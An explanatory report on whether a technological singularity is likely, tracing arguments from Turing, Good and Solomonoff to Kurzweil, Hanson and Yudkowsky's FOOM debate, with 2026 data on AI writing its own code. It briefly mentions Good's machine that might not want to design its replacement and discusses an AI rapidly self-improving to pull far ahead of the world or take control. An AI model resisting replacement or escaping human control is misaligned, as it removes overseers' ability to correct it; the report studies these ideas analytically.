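# Whether a technological singularity is likely, and what it would mean for how much of the universe is used

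## What a technological singularity is, and what would have to be true for one to happen

A technological singularity is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) drives progress so fast that years of advances arrive in months or less. The usual explanation of how one might happen is a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the work of building better AI systems, the resulting systems do more of that work or do it faster, and the cycle repeats. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists have argued since the 1950s about whether such a loop would keep accelerating, slow down or hit an obstacle. Since 2025 they have had data on the question, because AI companies now use their own models to write much of their code and run many of their experiments.

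Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems help make better AI systems. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses the term broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all the work or where the gains quickly fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough to make AI progress accelerate dramatically. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines.

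The loop can exist without an explosion, and on the wide definition it already does. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. An explosion is the usual route to a singularity, but perhaps not the only one. Progress might also speed up through spending, if AI companies earned enough from each model to buy many more chips for the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include this economic loop in their models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and expect it to be slower.

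Other writers define these terms differently. Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor autonomously, and says no one has built one yet. Cunningham and colleagues restrict "intelligence explosion" to capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a much stricter definition than the one used here. Two of them work at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and explain in a note that they stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Some people apply it to any feedback, others only to feedback strong enough for fully autonomous or ever-faster growth.

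### Three claims that share a word

"Singularity" itself has a worse problem, because people use it for three claims that do not imply one another.

One claim is of dramatic acceleration. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by the economist Tom Cunningham, collects several of the numbers economists have put on it. William Nordhaus set the threshold at economic growth of 20% a year. Robin Hanson imagined a world economy that doubled every week to month, compared with about every 15 years now. Both figures measure economic output, which could lag well behind progress in AI laboratories.

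Another claim is that nobody can predict what comes after a singularity. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made this claim in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he described a point at which people would have to discard their old models of the world because minds greater than human would be driving events. The claim doesn't depend on speed, since superhuman minds that arrived over a century would be as hard to predict as ones that arrived in a week.

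The third claim is mathematical. In some growth equations, a quantity passes every limit before a fixed date, which is called a finite-time singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real process to follow such an equation all the way to that date. Researchers take the date as a sign that the model must stop applying before then.

An example from Ord shows how much these claims can differ. If AI made AI research ten times as fast and then gave no further speed-up, a decade of progress at the old rate would happen every year, but the rate of progress would not approach infinity. That would be a singularity in the sense of dramatic acceleration, which is how this report uses the word from here on unless otherwise noted.

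Mixing the claims leads to contradictions as well as vagueness. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, divided them slightly differently, into accelerating change, unpredictability and intelligence explosion. He argued that the modest versions of these ideas support one another but the strong versions conflict. For example, extending the historical trend in computer chips to 2099 means making a prediction, which strong unpredictability rules out. It also assumes that progress keeps its human pace after smarter-than-human AI arrives, which a strong intelligence explosion rules out.

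In July 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both declared that the singularity had arrived, two months after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in its foothills. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* observes that they were using the same vocabulary for different positions. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Any working feedback loop would meet that definition, even a weak one. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sees the first stirrings of recursive self-improvement, while the technology executive Robert Szczerba sees no evidence of a runaway cycle. These views are compatible, because a feedback loop can exist without running away.

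### Doubling times

Researchers often state the pace of progress as a doubling time, which has a fairly clear meaning for software. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the compute (computing hardware and running time) needed to train a model to a given level, so doubling efficiency halves the compute. But intelligence has no agreed scale, as Ord points out, so "twice as intelligent" has no clear meaning.

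The table gives the year in which a quantity reaches various multiples of its starting level. The first doubling takes two years in every column.

| Multiple of starting level | Each doubling takes twice as long as the last | Each doubling takes two years | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 14 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 30 | 8 | 3.75 |
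| 1,024 | 2,046 | 20 | 3.996 |

If the doubling time is constant, growth is exponential. If it lengthens, growth is slower than exponential but need not stop. The quantity in the left-hand column, for example, gains the same absolute amount every year. If the doubling time shortens, growth is super-exponential, as in the right-hand column, which follows a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, retold by Ord. In that model, AI researchers keep improving computers, and faster computers speed up the researchers. However many doublings there are, they all happen before the end of year four.

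A quantity's doubling time can keep shrinking without the quantity ever becoming infinite. If the doublings took two years, then one year, then two-thirds of a year, then half a year, and so on, the quantity would reach 1,024 times its starting level in just under six years but would still be finite at every later date. For a singularity in the sense used here, a fall in the doubling time from two years to two months would be enough, even if it then stayed at two months.

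### Why a loop can help without running away

Which column a feedback loop resembles depends on how fast problems get harder. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research effort that AI supplies, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the extra effort arrives only when a doubling is complete. If the next doubling needs four times as much research as the last, it will take twice as long, as in the left-hand column. If it needs twice as much, it will take the same time. If it needs the same amount, it will take half as long.

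The loop speeds up progress even in the left-hand column. With research effort fixed and the same fourfold rise in difficulty, the doublings would take 2, 8, 32 and 128 years, and efficiency would reach sixteen times its starting level in year 170. With the loop, it reaches that level in year 30, although each doubling still takes longer than the one before.

Economists say research has diminishing returns when each improvement takes more research than the last. They measure the balance between effort and difficulty with *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Growth accelerates if *r* is above 1. In a more general version of the test, Cunningham and colleagues consider how much the flow of new improvements would rise if algorithmic efficiency rose by 1% while human labour and compute stayed fixed. If the flow rises by less than 1%, growth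 fizzles out; at exactly 1%, growth is steadily exponential; above 1%, growth accelerates and sustains itself. They add that a loop may pass the test for a while, produce a growth spurt, and then fail it.

### The chain of conditions

A singularity by the usual route therefore requires several things to be true at once. The first is that machines can do AI research. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals. These gaps may not have to close completely. Anthropic argues that progress would still compound if people only set the direction, since each person would steer far more work. Those people might then become the slowest part of the process.

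The improvements also have to help produce further improvements. A model that gets better at designing training runs helps AI research far more than one that gets better at translation. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy, and they think acceleration in the narrow kind is more likely in the near term. If that acceleration never spread beyond software, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, it would be uneven and perhaps too small to count as a singularity.

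The returns also have to be strong enough to outpace rising difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, to roughly estimate that acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic staff estimated in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is about 9% per point over the 16 points gained since February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is exaggerated, which would make the true return lower. But 9% is an average over a period in which they believe the return was rising, and some of the inputs are little better than guesses. The estimate is decent evidence that the loop was below the threshold in that period, but weak evidence about 2027.

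There must also be no fatal bottleneck, meaning a step that nobody can speed up or automate and that limits the whole process. Suppose that two processes each use half of the compute in training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute for that process to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, compute for experiments and high-quality data among the possible bottlenecks. A mild case has already occurred at Anthropic, where human review of code became the constraint once Claude was producing far more of it. Whether any bottleneck would be fatal is an open question, and METR's researchers do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

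Lastly, there must be no defeater, meaning an outside event or decision that stops a development people otherwise expect, such as a catastrophe, a collapse in the supply of chips or a ban. Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Shivam reports that more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies asked governments in July 2026 to prepare tools for slowing development. Vinge argued that automation gives such an advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. His argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay.

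Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions gives the chance that all of them hold only if each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Five such probabilities of 80% come to about 33%. A machine that was excellent at AI research would also be good at finding ways round bottlenecks, so some of the later probabilities should rise once the earlier conditions are met.

### "Ever" and "before 2030"

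The probability of the same chain depends on the deadline. Suppose, for illustration, that each year from 2027 there is a 2% chance that a singularity begins and a 0.5% chance that something, such as human extinction, permanently rules one out. There is then about a 6% chance that a singularity begins before 2030 and an 80% chance that one ever does.

A shortage of chips, the poor research judgment of current models or a ban in one country might each prevent a singularity before 2030 but hardly matter by 2130. Doubts about whether a singularity is possible in principle don't shrink with time. Someone who thinks it 50% likely that returns to AI research are always too weak for one should halve both numbers in the illustration.

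In his paper, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also acknowledged that the singularity might never happen, for instance if single neurons compute far more than most people supposed. If greater-than-human intelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, his dates will have been wrong, but the case for the loop will be only a little weaker.

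Recent forecasts cover only part of what a singularity would require. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a chance of at least 60% that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, which would be one step towards a singularity. In a METR study of August 2025, AI experts gave a median chance of 20%, and forecasters with strong track records 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. This is closer to a forecast of acceleration, but it predates all the evidence from 2026. Neither forecast covers what happens after its deadline.

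Whether a singularity happens could affect how much of the universe is used, because one could quickly give a civilization from Earth the means to settle the reachable universe, which consists of the galaxies that a probe leaving now could eventually reach as space expands. Whether a singularity ever happens probably matters more than whether it happens soon, since growth beyond the solar system is slow anyway, as Ord remarks. A more gradual route to the same technology might also work as well.

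## The first arguments, 1951 to 1993

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk on a BBC radio discussion programme, the British mathematician Alan Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He gave no rate, saying only that it "would not take long". He pointed out that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, and he concluded that people should expect them to take control at some stage. His argument relied on machines learning and, like the other earliest arguments that machines would overtake people, had little to do with machines building machines.

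Other computing pioneers were more cautious in public. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) describes a 1951 talk in which the Cambridge physicist Douglas Hartree told listeners that a computer follows its instructions blindly and that the programmer has to do all the thinking in advance. If he was right, a machine could never design anything cleverer than what its programmer had already worked out.

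### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann had already discussed a more general form of this objection in lectures in Illinois in December 1949, published as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He compared two intuitions that seem obvious but contradict each other. One is that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, because it needs a full description of each part as well as rules for making it, so complexity should fall with each generation of machines. The other is that living things descend from much simpler ones.

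He answered that each intuition is right on one side of a critical size. Below it, an automaton (a self-operating machine, real or theoretical) can build only simpler automata. Above it, automata can build others more complex than themselves, and the process "can become explosive". He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but said he had no good estimate.

To show that complexity need not fall, he designed, on paper, a machine that follows instructions on a tape. One component builds whatever the tape describes, another copies the tape, and a controller runs the two in turn. If the tape describes the machine itself, the machine builds a second one with its own tape. If the tape describes the machine plus an extra device, the offspring has a device that its parent lacked.

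This establishes less than the word "explosive" suggests, because the threshold concerns whether complexity can rise at all, not how fast. A description of a more complex machine is about as complex as that machine, as von Neumann acknowledged, so the new complexity has to come from whatever writes the tape. His own example was random changes to the tape, most of which would be lethal. Evolution works that way and is slow.

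The word "singularity" comes from a different conversation. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary, the mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled discussing with von Neumann how ever faster technological progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Ulam didn't connect the idea with automata, and Vinge later judged that von Neumann had been thinking of ordinary progress.

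### Good's argument

Von Neumann's automata had nothing intelligent to write their tapes, and I. J. Good proposed that the machines themselves could do it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates Good's first account of this process to 1959, but Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave a more concrete version. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good wrote that at that stage there would "unquestionably" be an explosive development in science, meaning one far faster than any before.

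In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good made the argument in a few sentences and used the word "unquestionably". With its unstated steps filled in, the argument is as follows.

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
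4. One of the machines it can design is better than itself.
5. Each successor can design another that is better by at least the same proportion, in no more time.
6. So machine intelligence explodes, and human intelligence is far behind.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 is a fair inference if the machine can match the whole community that built it, which it probably could if people ran many copies of it. The machine was the best its builders could do, so a better designer should be able to improve on it.

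Good never stated step 5, though his "unquestionably" depends on it. Skill at design, like intelligence, has no agreed scale, but if it did, and each machine were 10% better than the last, the fiftieth successor would be about 117 times as good as the first machine. If the gain instead halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, every machine would still design a better one, but none would ever be even 22% better than the first. If each gain stayed at 10% but took 20% longer than the one before, starting from one year, the fiftieth successor would arrive after about 45,000 years. Steps 1 to 4 are true in all three cases, so they can't establish an explosion by themselves.

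Even if step 5 is true, it guarantees only steady exponential growth. Whether that would amount to a singularity depends on the generation time (the time it takes to go round the loop once). Fifty generations would take about four years at a month each, or five centuries at ten years each. The claim that human intelligence would be far behind does not depend on an explosion, because any machine that fits the definition in step 1 would already be far ahead.

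The closest Good came to giving evidence for step 5 was his remark about the baby Newton. If a great mind costs only a small percentage more than an ordinary one, large gains in ability cost little near the human level. That is some reason to expect the first few successors to be much better, but it is weak evidence about the fiftieth.

Good was more doubtful in his 1962 essay than in the famous passage of 1965. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely, and that a brain with too many neurons might have problems of organisation that could not be overcome. He also noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, in which case people could let it improve itself instead. An editor's note at the end adds that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time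 over them. A similar worry motivates the economists' measure *r*.

Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. These errors suggest that he underestimated how hard step 1 was, but they are little evidence about step 5, which nobody could test until step 1 was at least partly true. He was more accurate about the kind of machine. In the abstract of the 1965 paper, he expected the first one to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", which reasonably describes the systems that AI companies now build.

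### Solomonoff's equations

Good's argument includes no timescale. Solomonoff (1985) supplied one in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* by asking what would happen if machines did the research that makes computers cheaper.

The simplest version is the one Ord retells, which produced the right-hand column of the earlier table. Once machines do the research, each doubling of computing speed halves the time they need for the next one:

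2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The sum is 4 because the time left always equals the length of the doubling that has just finished. Two years remain after the first doubling, and one year remains after the second. The tenth doubling would take about 34 hours, the twentieth two minutes and the thirtieth about a tenth of a second.

Nobody could design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in two minutes, so at least one of the model's assumptions must fail. Three of them matter, and they fail in different ways.

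The model assumes labour is the only input, but chip making also needs factories, equipment and money. Suppose each doubling includes a year of building a factory, which faster researchers can't speed up. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, but never less than one. Progress ends up at about twice its old pace, far short of a singularity.

It also assumes that each doubling needs no more research than the last. If each needed 50% more, the doublings would take 2 years, 1.5, 1.125 and so on, for a total of 8 years instead of 4. A moderate rise in difficulty therefore only delays the infinity, while a larger one, such as the twofold and fourfold rises described earlier, prevents it.

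The last assumption is that a cycle can become arbitrarily short. If no cycle could be shorter than a month, computing speed would never become infinite, but it would double twelve times a year, a 4,096-fold increase. A minimum cycle length, the main point of Ord's 2026 objection, therefore rules out the mathematical singularity but not necessarily the technological one, while a fixed delay of a year in every cycle rules out both.

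Solomonoff himself did not use the series. His model has two equations, and money is in one of them:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, and *x* is the amount of computing that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the steady rate of spending on AI researchers. Under these equations, the community grows as fast as money can buy machines, and computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. He set *A* so that a community of the original size would halve the cost of computing every four years, and one twice as large would halve it every two.

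With *R* = 1, one year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community at starting prices. By Solomonoff's figures, the community then becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of the spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Any positive spending eventually produces the same result. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because cheaper computing soon makes up for the smaller budget.

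In 1985 Solomonoff estimated that the hardware for one human brain cost about $10 million, so ten thousand of them would cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025. If $10 million a year were spent from then on, the infinity would arrive about eleven years later, in 2036. Solomonoff expected growth of at least a hundredfold in those eleven years, enough to produce something like a century of inventions in a single year. He did not believe in the infinity itself, writing that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down.

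He acknowledged that the paper's weak point is its assumption that computing keeps getting cheaper. Up to then this had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see several more coming, but for those beyond them he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". His equations also assume that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In an afterthought he suggested that this was too pessimistic for machines, since the parts of one large machine can share ideas far better than separate people can. He didn't consider that it might be too optimistic, because a larger community might duplicate more of its work.

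### Vinge's forecast

Solomonoff's loop needs machines that can already do research. In the 1993 essay that made "singularity" the usual word, Vinge listed four ways something smarter than people might arrive. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might wake up together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because nature has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind.

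Vinge's argument works with any of the four routes, since it starts once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, whereas people can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected minds that run such tests even faster to bring a comparable jump. He saw no reason why they would not go on to create still more intelligent minds in even less time. This is step 5 of Good's argument, with the added claim that each generation arrives faster than the last, and Vinge supports it mostly by noting that he knows of no obstacle. The comparison with evolution shows that one such jump has happened, but not that a second would lead to a third.

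Vinge was more careful about what speed alone could achieve. He called a human-like mind that merely ran faster "weak superhumanity", and he doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. This doubt limits Solomonoff's model, in which the machines become more numerous but never more intelligent. The model still allows for dramatic change, because its machines start out as good as human scientists and could do a century of human science in one year.

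Vinge also described a world in which the singularity never happened. Participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines had mostly agreed that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed. In that case, 1992 hardware might be ten billion times too weak. Hardware performance would then start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the design of new chips. Computers would be very powerful, but none would ever wake up. He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

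The levelling off did not happen as Vinge described it. The clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped rising much in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers kept increasing total computing power by running many processors at once, and modern AI depends on chips that work this way. Vinge's failure case is still interesting because it reverses Solomonoff's assumption about difficulty. In it, chip design gets so much harder that progress stops without machine designers. Automation would then be needed just to keep up the old pace, and a feedback loop could work well without speeding up progress.

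Vinge's window for greater-than-human intelligence, 2005 to 2030, has four years left and has so far held up better than Good's dates. His abstract made a bolder claim, that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, but in 2023 no system surpassed people across the board. By late 2026 AI systems were better than most people at a growing range of intellectual work, but Anthropic still reported large gaps in its models' ability to choose research goals.

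Vinge was probably wrong about which route would be easiest. Neither brain implants nor biology has produced anyone superhuman, while AI has advanced quickly. Still, the current arrangement at AI companies partly resembles his second choice, since people set the direction and models write most of the code. The idea of a singularity has become commonplace before the event, as he expected. He also expected the event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it.

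## Growth curves, and a dispute over speed, 1998 to 2008

Good and Vinge argued from what superhuman machines would be able to do. Around the turn of the century, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the economist Robin Hanson looked for evidence in past trends instead. Kurzweil extended curves of technological progress, and Hanson did much the same with economic growth.

### The law of accelerating returns

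Kurzweil (2001) claimed in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolution speeds up because each stage provides better tools for the next, and that technology continues what biology began. In his account, progress with any single method follows an S-curve, starting slowly, becoming rapid and levelling off as the method nears its limits. People then switch to a new method and growth continues. He counted Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the fifth such method in computing. He expected it to run out by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

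His best evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which plotted how much speed $1,000 would buy. Steady exponential growth would make a straight line on the chart's logarithmic scale, but his points curved upwards. The speed $1,000 would buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

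Kurzweil also claimed that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Ten years at twice that rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times add up to 20,460 years. This claim has much weaker support than the chart of speed and price, because "technical progress" has no unit of measurement.

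The formula Kurzweil fitted to the computing curve gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000 and about four months in 2100. Even that acceleration would not amount to a singularity unless machines also took over the thinking, and Kurzweil agreed that hardware alone was not enough.

The curve also overshot. Kurzweil forecast that around 2023, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. A 2023 graphics card at roughly that price performed about 5 × 10¹³ standard calculations per second, some 400 times fewer. Counting the simpler arithmetic that neural networks can use would narrow the gap but not close it. Computing had become far cheaper, but the doubling time had not kept shrinking.

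### The 2003 exchange

Kurzweil also offered equations to explain the curve. Let *V* be the computing power a dollar buys and *W* the knowledge of how to build computers:

V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Knowledge makes better computers, and better computers add to knowledge faster. This loop alone produces exponential growth at a constant rate. To get the acceleration in his data, Kurzweil multiplied *V* in the second equation by a budget that grows exponentially and independently, which makes growth doubly exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises exponentially. The acceleration in this model therefore comes from rising spending, not self-improvement, and spending on computers can't outgrow the rest of the economy for ever.

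The roboticist Hans Moravec had a more explosive model. In 2003 Kurzweil's website published a discussion in which Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge compared equations of this kind. Moravec reasoned that computing power should grow exponentially with knowledge, since each improvement multiplies the effect of the others:

V = eᵂ

If people add knowledge at a steady rate, this gives Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, and twice the computing power means twice the rate of discovery, then:

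dW/dt = V = eᵂ

Knowledge and computing power now both become infinite at a finite date. Each doubling of *V* takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's series.

Growth stays finite if extra computing helps research much less. Suppose the rate of discovery rises only with the logarithm of computing power, so that going from a million units to a trillion merely doubles it:

dW/dt = log V = W

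Knowledge (*W*) then grows exponentially and computing power (*V*) grows doubly exponentially. The doubling time of computing power keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. With Moravec's link between *V* and *W*, the logarithmic rule makes *V* grow at the rate *V* log *V*, so *V* never becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord showed in 2026 that if the logarithm in that rate is raised to any power above 1, even 1.01, *V* becomes infinite at a finite date.

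Kurzweil preferred doubly exponential growth. It matched his chart, and his idea of a singularity didn't require the curve to reach infinity. He had written in 2001 that growth rates would remain finite and that the change would look like a rupture only to people with present-day minds. He also accepted that matter and energy can support only so much intelligence, though he thought this limit would not matter for a century or more.

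Which rule is right depends on how much research extra computing produces. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, discussed how chess programs that search through possible moves usually need exponentially more computing for steady gains in rating, while people seem to make steady gains from steady extra study. He thought this unsurprising, because people use the regularities of the game instead of searching every line of play. On that view, a machine that did research by brute force would follow the logarithmic rule, but one that understood its subject could do much better.

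### Who chooses the milestones

Kurzweil supported the wider law with a list of milestones. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the major changes of the Cambrian period (when most animal groups appeared) took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web took only a few years. The main objection is that the shape of the curve depends on the choice of milestones.

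Suppose people had made exactly one important invention every year for 10,000 years. A historian who knows recent events best lists three from the last ten years, three from the 90 years before that, three from the previous 900 and three from the previous 9,000. The average gap between the listed inventions falls from 3,000 years to 300, then 30, then about three. Progress seems to accelerate towards infinity in the year the historian is writing, whenever that is, although its rate never changed.

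Kurzweil's list also shifts from kinds of animal to kinds of product. He later combined fifteen lists drawn up by different people, which deals with the suspicion that he picked convenient events, but not with the possibility that all fifteen share a bias towards the recent past. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes the law as a supposed proof that the singularity is inevitable, and a list of milestones is too weak to prove that. The chart of computing costs is less open to these objections to the list because it tracks one measurable quantity.

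### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson also tracked one quantity, the estimated output of the world economy over two million years. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) described this history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth separated by jumps. In his preferred version, the hunting economy doubled about every 224,000 years and the farming economy about every 909 years. The industrial economy would double every 6.3 years once it was fully established. Output grew more than a hundred times as fast in each period as in the one before.

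The rival description was a single smooth curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population, and their paper gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. The population on that day was a little over eight billion. Hanson's best curve of this type for economic output became infinite in 2004 and missed the data by 10% on average, while his growth modes missed by less than 2%. The growth modes fit better partly because they have more adjustable parameters.

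Population stopped following the curve because people in rich countries have fewer children. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that this might not slow growth if machines could substitute for human labour. The failure of the 1960 forecast is therefore weak evidence against a singularity driven by AI.

Hanson then estimated that if another jump resembled the earlier ones, the new economy would double about every one to two weeks. The date was harder to estimate. Hunting lasted for about nine doublings of output and farming for about eight, so by that standard the next mode was already overdue in 2000. Comparing industry with the growth of animal brains, which doubled about 16 times before humans appeared, gave a date of 2072.

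He tested the method by using only data up to 1900. A simpler version of the model predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted 22-fold, because it put the full arrival of industry 40 years too late. With the full data, the preferred version put that arrival at 2020, which implies an economy doubling every 12 or 13 years by then. But the real economy was growing by about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over 20 years.

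The data are also thin, as only two population estimates cover the whole period before 10,000 BC. A commenter on the essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* who had modelled such figures said they are so bad that mathematics might give no more insight than informal debate. Hanson's own estimates changed a good deal. In a June 1998 email, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he had put the next doubling time at between one month and four years.

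Two or three past jumps can't show that another is coming, let alone when. But economic growth has become dozens of times faster at least twice, which counts against the idea that it never could. This evidence is also useful because, unlike arguments such as Good's, it doesn't depend on a theory of AI.

Past jumps also don't show what would cause the next one. In a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson proposed machines that could replace people as the cause. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so such machines would matter far more than a better version of anything else. He expected them to be whole-brain emulations, computer models of particular human brains scanned in fine detail. Once one existed, companies could copy it cheaply. Growth could speed up enormously without the machines becoming any smarter than people.

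The article says Hanson expects such a change. He complained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that this wording was too bold and that his last draft had said only that the change "may" happen.

### The debate of 2008

Later that year Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the same blog about how a jump would unfold. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself, within weeks or hours, until it was far more capable than anything else in the world. He called this "FOOM". Hanson expected many AIs, companies and customers to improve together and trade what they learned. An economy that doubles every few weeks is also a singularity, so they disagreed mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else, and less about whether a singularity could happen.

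Yudkowsky's best historical argument came from the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection has no foresight and its power stays roughly constant, and in about five million years it made the brains of human ancestors around five times as large. Their abilities seem to have grown at a steady or increasing rate, with no sign that adding intelligence was becoming prohibitively hard. An AI could expand much faster, perhaps onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. He also thought one large mind was more capable than many small ones, since four chimpanzees together can't match one human.

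He said the comparison only lightly suggested a sudden jump. One difficulty is that anatomically modern people lived for well over 100,000 years before their tools and art became much more sophisticated. This delay fits Hanson's view that shared knowledge matters at least as much as the individual brain.

Yudkowsky also argued from the feedback loop in self-improvement. If human researchers with fixed brains produce exponential progress, then researchers who improve along with their results should progress much faster, or else run out of improvements and stop. Steady progress at a pace people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A reader asked how he could call this unlikely while also doubting that mathematics could predict the path. Yudkowsky answered that the range of speeds people could follow is narrow, so an AI would probably fall outside it. One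 reply was that the AI would start within that range, because people would do all the early work and go on making the parts. Another reader objected that the simplest equation for a loop allows any growth rate, so there is no sharp division between fast and slow.

Hanson's best example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team should build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and repeat the process. By 1968 his group could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext, years ahead of everyone else. Yet the tools did not make the group radically more productive, even at improving tools. The group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

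Hanson also argued that the advantage of going first had shrunk over time. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but the pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage because others could copy them. He expected information to leak even more easily in future. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak to be a fair test, since his tools helped people work but didn't improve the minds doing the designing. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves human evolution as the main precedent for a strong enough loop.

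### Whose predictions held up

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 scorecard, compares the two men's writing with later events by asking whose followers would have been more surprised. It finds Hanson a little ahead. The table extends the comparison to late 2026 and adds the central question.

| Question | Yudkowsky in the debate | Hanson in the debate | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will typing facts into a database by hand lead to general AI? | No | Promising | Yudkowsky was right |
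| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, slightly more likely | Yudkowsky was right |
| Can AI projects easily use one another's advances? | No | Yes, as designs become standard | Hanson was mostly right |
| Does powerful AI need enormous computing power? | No | Largely yes | Hanson was right about training |
| Will one system pull far ahead of the world within weeks? | Yes | No | It hasn't happened, but the test isn't over |

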